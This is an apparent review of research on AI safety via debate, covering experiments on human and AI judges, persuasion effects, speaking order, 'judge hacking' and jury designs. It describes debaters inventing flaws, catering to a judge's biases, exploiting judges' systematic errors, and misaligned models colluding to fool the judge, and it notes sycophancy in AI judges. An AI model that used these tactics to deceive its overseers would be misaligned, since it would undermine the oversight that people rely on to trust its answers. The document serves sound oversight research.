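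Before some debates, a model chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who leaned against its belief. In one case, a model that put duty above retribution was told to expect a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. The description was used only to test how they would choose, and the model that actually judged the debates was told to be objective.

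This result is worrying for efforts to expose hidden assumptions, because a challenger rewarded for winning may avoid questioning premises the judge already holds, and those are the premises the judge most needs someone to question.

Models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues interpret this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have shared many of the debaters' moral views. If so, the debaters could have been more persuasive because the judge already agreed with them, even if sincerity made no difference.

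A separate model that compared arguments directly rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. Assigning a model a side it disagrees with may therefore produce well-written objections that persuade less often. The second speaker also had a significant advantage when debaters took turns. A challenger has the same advantage if it speaks after the respondent and nobody can reply.

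### Adversarial and cooperative questioning

The DeepMind team defends using an adversary on the grounds that developers keep only Alice's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. Bob's honesty therefore matters only through its effect on her. In their blog post, the researchers compare Bob to a lawyer who argues a client's case regardless of guilt, and say that his lying would not mean the method had failed.

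One of their experiments supports this. They instructed Bob to lead a weakened judge to the wrong conclusion, and he invented flaws throughout training. The judge became less reliable, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary Bob. False objections can still do harm if they become so persuasive that correct answers no longer earn a reward, as happened when Bob had no word limit.

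Opposed rewards also discourage collusion. Disagreement resolution lacks this safeguard, because Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts are honest. But the DeepMind team accepts that, even with opposed rewards, models that are already misaligned could work together in a debate to fool the judge.

The case for cooperation is stronger when someone needs to use the objections. A doctor reviewing the argument for the new treatment needs to know which of its assumptions are doubtful. If most of the objections are invented, the doctor still has to investigate each one, and may give up before reaching the objection about how ill the patients were. Models that can concede a point leave the reader fewer objections to check, but they may concede too much.

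Developers could also keep the adversary but penalise false objections, provided someone can check them. Suppose a challenger gains 1 point for a confirmed fault, loses k points for an invented one and gets nothing for staying silent. If it assigns an objection probability p of being right, raising the objection earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). With k = 1, the challenger should object when p is above 50%, and with k = 3, when p is above 75%.

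A heavy penalty would suppress some of the most useful objections. A challenger that hasn't seen the medical records might think there is only a 40% chance that the patients on the new treatment were less ill, so it would stay silent even with k = 1. In cross-examination, it can instead ask how ill each group was at the start. The penalty wouldn't apply, because a question can't be false, and a limit on the number of questions would discourage the challenger from asking about everything.

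## Whether judges recognise what has been exposed

A challenger can find a hidden assumption, explain why it is false and still lose the debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* closely examines 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge in the experiment, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles. In eleven of these, the judge made errors in its own reasoning, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. The other twelve were about questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater got the judge to accept a reading that suited the wrong answer. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

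Transcripts like these can show whether a judge used what the debate had exposed, which a count of correct verdicts can't.

Judges also have their own assumptions. In the treatment example, the challenger objects that the patients on the new treatment were less ill at the start. A judge who assumes that newer treatments are better may dismiss this as a quibble, while one who distrusts drug companies may accept it without looking at the figures. The second judge reaches the right verdict, but would have reached it whatever the challenger said.

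### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

In early experiments, judges answered questions about long stories they couldn't read in full. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer them. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debates between people did better than consultancy, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped both people and weaker models judge correctly, and that selecting the debaters for persuasiveness helped further. These debaters could quote passages the judge hadn't seen. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge directly, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report that reviews this work. Much of the early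 success may therefore have come from supplying missing evidence. Recognising a hidden assumption is a different task because the judge may already have every relevant figure, as in the table of survival rates.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, selected 68 judges based on their existing beliefs about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. They judged specific claims from a fact-checked collection. Holding mainstream views isn't enough to judge such claims correctly. For example, someone who believes that masks work may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones.

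Each judge gave a first verdict, then questioned either two opposing copies of GPT-4o or a single GPT-4o consultant. The study covered 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after the questioning.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

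Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues also report benefits of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, but these figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. The gap is larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. The gap for sceptical judges is not statistically significant.

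Most of the harm from consultancy came when the consultant argued against a correct answer. In those cases, mainstream judges kept their answer only 39.5% of the time, and sceptical judges 60.9%. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of sessions with an opponent present.

Debate corrected a smaller share of judges' errors when the judges were more confident. It corrected 61.5% of wrong answers given with low confidence, 50.0% with moderate confidence and 33.3% with high confidence. This is a problem for exposing hidden assumptions, because a premise that seems too obvious to state is often one the judge also holds confidently.

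Judges were overconfident after both procedures, though less so after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

### Judges of unfamiliar science

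People had heard a great deal about COVID-19 before they took part. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, and sorted judges by whether their general belief about the topic was true or false.

One topic was images of black holes. A judge might assume that nobody can photograph a black hole, because no light escapes from it. The judge has to choose between two statements about 2020. The true statement is that the pandemic stopped a telescope team from capturing a new image of a particular black hole. The false one is that researchers suspended their efforts because of the pandemic and a lack of progress. The assumption makes the false statement look more plausible. In this design the judge holds the hidden assumption, and the debaters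 have to overcome it without being told what the judge believes.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements, each in three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 human judges were divided among five conditions. Judges who read a debate and then answered the question debated improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Those who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

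The improvement within the debate group is better evidence than the comparison with consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and the final figures are only nine points apart. With about a hundred people in each condition, that gap could easily be due to chance. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Another condition comes closer to measuring whether a debate exposed the underlying assumption, because judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. Judges might do better on the new question if they had given up the idea that black holes can't be photographed, but not if they had only learned which statement to pick. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The true accuracy after the debate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 67%, so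 the benefit may not have carried over at all.

Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Among judges who read debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could act only on confident verdicts, but would then have to discard the rest, which are many.

Judges' confidence is less reliable when nobody argues the other side. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked people to use online research to check GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants were more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. Some also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, whose answers could reveal whether its original answer was right, but the list gave them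 no overall advantage.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, the successful conversations contained 4.5 human messages on average and the unsuccessful ones 5.6. People probably ask more when a question is hard, so this doesn't mean questioning did harm. But the participants may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy raises accuracy without anyone evaluating an argument, and it offers no protection once the model outperforms the judge on every topic.

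### AI judges of the same debates

Developers would often use an AI judge, because training by debate requires far more verdicts than people could give. Carro and colleagues had several models judge their science debates. The table shows the accuracy of six that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
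| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate could add little. Gemma is a small model, and its loss fits Irving and Askell's 2019 idea that debate helps only judges capable enough to follow it.

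The researchers also instructed models to adopt a false general belief, such as that nobody has photographed a black hole. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% after it. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told the models to speak from the assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may therefore have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognise a good argument.

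AI judges did better in the COVID-19 study. Rahman and colleagues gave models personas modelled on people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for models without personas and 70.1% for human judges. Whether an assigned belief helps or harms an AI judge seems to depend on how strongly it overrides the model's knowledge.

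### How much the advocate matters

An ideal judge would respond to a sound objection even if the challenger put it clumsily. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, measured how far AI judges fall short of this. They used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which at least one of the original judges had dissented. These cases have no agreed right answer, so the researchers measured whether the verdict depended on who was arguing.

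Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case. For each trial, the researchers drew two arguments at random from different models and gave them to the judge. Every advocate was equally likely to be on either side, so each should win about half its cases if the quality of the advocacy makes no difference. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n cases against each other, the judge's persuadability is:

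|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the score is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate always wins.

The researchers tested 20 judge set-ups, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of cases on average, and 63% to over 90% in the most uneven pairings. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle warns that this would favour whoever can afford the best advocates. Debate between two copies of one model avoids much of that inequality, although one copy may still have an easier case to argue.

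A low score can mean that a judge reasons independently or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To tell which, the researchers also gave each judge a single argument against the answer it had reached alone. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest scores when two advocates argued, but it abandoned its own answer 82% of the time when it heard only one. It had seemed independent because the two arguments cancelled out. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its higher reasoning setting, abandoned its answer only 7% of the time. A challenger can be useful with a judge like Gemini, which holds a view and can weigh an objection to it, but is of very little use with one like GPT-5 nano.

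Claude models behaved oddly in this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, changed its answer 11% of the time when it received the opposing argument in a fresh conversation, but 55% of the time when the argument came as a user's reply in a conversation containing its earlier answer. The likely cause is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Using two opposing advocates largely avoids this problem, because the judge has no single user's opinion to agree with.

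The study gives some evidence that judges respond to content as well as style. Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against itself and gave one version a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed version won more often in all eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. But because the cases have no right answers, the experiment can't show whether persuasion made the verdicts better or worse.

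### Rhetorical manipulation

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested persuasion where the right answer was known. They took four detective stories and had one model accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. Each side set the scene, made its case and replied to the other. The researchers then rewrote one side's case and reply in one of four ways:

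- For anchoring, they changed where the argument returned to earlier information, so that first impressions would carry more weight.
- For fallacies, they added faulty reasoning such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation.
- For jargon, they used technical or legal-sounding language that added no substance.
- For verbosity, they made the argument longer and gave it an extra supporting reason.

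The experiment used 64 manipulated debates, half of which helped the side that was right, and four unaltered ones. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit. The manipulations moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The experiment can't show which techniques work. The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was statistically significant. The figure for verbosity is also the hardest to interpret, since a judge might reasonably give some weight to an extra reason.

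Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising a manipulation may protect a judge against it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid suggesting it, so participants who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

The way the researchers selected debates affects how far the result extends to real ones. They kept a rewritten debate only if at least one of six AI judges moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. A random piece of jargon would probably have less effect than the examples that passed this filter. But training applies a similar filter, because a debater rewarded for winning learns whatever sways the judge, as the challengers trained against AI judges did.

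A more serious limitation is that Liu and colleagues left the opponent's turns as they were in the original debate, so the opponent replied to an argument that the judge never saw. Nobody pointed out the false dilemma or asked what the jargon meant. Irving and colleagues expected an opponent to do this, and to win by exposing the attempt at manipulation. The 8.6 points therefore measure how far unchallenged rhetoric moves people. Letting the opponent read and answer the manipulated argument would test cross-examination much better.

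### Speaking order

Human judges in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as a substantial effect of speaking order, but they fixed the order within each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could partly reflect differences in how hard the stories were. The first speaker won 63% of debates in one pair of stories and 59% in the other, as one would expect if speaking first helped, but four stories are too few to be sure.

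AI judges do not consistently favour the side that comes first or the side that comes second. Of the 20 legal judges, three significantly favoured the party presented first and five the party presented second. In the 2025 experiment on debaters who argued against their own beliefs, the AI judge favoured whoever spoke second.

A judge can show almost no preference for either position on average and still give unstable verdicts. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the highest rate, whereas tossing a coin would change about half the verdicts. It still chose the first party only 51.3% of the time, because its changes in one direction cancelled out those in the other.

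Running every debate in both orders would show whether the order influences the judge, but it would double the number of debates. If the verdict changes, the developer knows that something other than the arguments decided it. A verdict that stays the same can still be wrong, because a judge who shares a false assumption with the respondent will overlook it in either order.

### Judge hacking

Errors that a debater can predict are more dangerous than random ones. A large enough group of judges will almost certainly reach the right majority verdict if 40% of people misjudge a question, but the wrong one if 60% do. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting judges' systematic errors instead of by being right. Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that it could let dishonest debaters win, particularly in debates that repeatedly split a claim into smaller ones. Carro and colleagues summarise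 that argument and test some of the suggested remedies.

Splitting a claim makes the problem worse because the debaters influence which question reaches the judge. Suppose that judges get 2% of questions systematically wrong, and that a dishonest respondent can steer the debate towards any of 50 questions. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) that judges get at least one of the 50 wrong. A judge who is 98% accurate on ordinary questions could therefore be wrong in most debates with a dishonest respondent. Testing judges on typical questions would not reveal this, and Voudouris and colleagues argue that designers need to consider the worst question a debater could reach.

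UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a rule meant to tolerate such errors. The rule assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The challenger may overwrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the respondent can win exactly when it has an argument that holds up whichever answers the challenger overwrites.

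Suppose the case for the new treatment depends on a single judgement that the two groups of patients were alike. The challenger wins by overwriting that judgement. A case built on several independent trials might survive, because it doesn't depend on any single judgement.

As in cross-examination, the rule relies on a copy of the challenger saved at the start of the debate. Whenever a question reaches the judge, a fresh instance of that copy decides whether to reject the judge's answer. The developers would also test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers.

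Researchers would have to decide which questions to sample. If they sample ordinary questions, trained debaters might steer towards strange ones that rarely come up outside debates, and judges could be wrong about nearly all of those while staying within the limit on their overall error rate. If they sample the questions that arise in trained debates, they can observe how often each comes up, but they still have to assume that judges rarely get them wrong.

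Readers of the post also objected that nobody can measure ε on questions whose right answers are unknown. They added that all the questions about one narrow subject may together make up less than ε of the total, in which case the challenger could overwrite every answer that bears on the dispute. One suggestion for setting ε is to raise it until the procedure stops producing useful work and then reduce it slightly, but no experiment has tested this rule.

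### Juries and votes

Voudouris and colleagues also suggest replacing the single judge with a jury of people or models that make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining verdicts, including a simple majority vote and a vote weighted by each judge's stated confidence. If two judges choose Alice with confidence of 40 and 45 and a third chooses Bob with 95, Alice wins the majority vote, but Bob wins the weighted vote by 95 to 85.

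Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges' simple votes from 43.1% to 62.5%, and of their weighted votes from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers calculated these figures from existing answers from participants in other conditions, not from new groups, but they are still the highest final accuracies for human judges in the study. Judges who discussed the question among themselves after reading the transcript did not improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

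Voting did not significantly improve the AI judges. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 52.5% to 55.3% with a weighted vote, and panels of seven did no better. The copies probably shared many errors, and the researchers had given most members of each panel the same belief.

Discussion among copies mostly led to conformity. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. In panels of seven copies, minority judges gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% of the time compared with 8.6%).

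Panels of different models reversed this pattern. Their minority judges gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of individual judges on these seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy in panels of copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the experiment can't show whether the models or the personas made the difference. The researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels, perhaps the most promising combination.

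These results favour collecting verdicts independently in cross-examination, at least when the judges are similar. If one judge out of three recognises that the patients were not comparable, a discussion among copies is more likely to change that judge's mind than to convince the other two.

### Checklists and attention to evidence

Courts face similar problems. In 2007, Guthrie and colleagues documented how often trained judges rely on intuition, and proposed checklists and other structured procedures to slow them down. Liu and colleagues suggest adapting these to AI debate by having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide. They didn't test a checklist, but they report that such procedures have made different judges' decisions more consistent. More consistent decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, though, and a checklist that omits a common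 assumption could make every judge miss it.

Of the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as a suspect's motive or opportunity. This is only a correlation. Better judges may look for physical evidence without being told to, and in these four stories it may have pointed to the culprit more clearly than motive did. To test whether such guidance helps, an experiment would have to tell some judges, chosen at random, to focus on physical evidence.

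There is more direct evidence on instructions and procedures for AI judges, though it doesn't come from debates. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias in models that choose between two answers. The largest bias was towards style, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 depending on the model, while bias towards an answer because of its position was at most 0.04. A combination of methods raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the benchmark verdicts by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were smaller and not significant.

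Removing formatting before the judge reads a debate would be easy, and it would stop a challenger from winning votes with bold type. But it would not help the judge recognise a false premise that the judge already believes.
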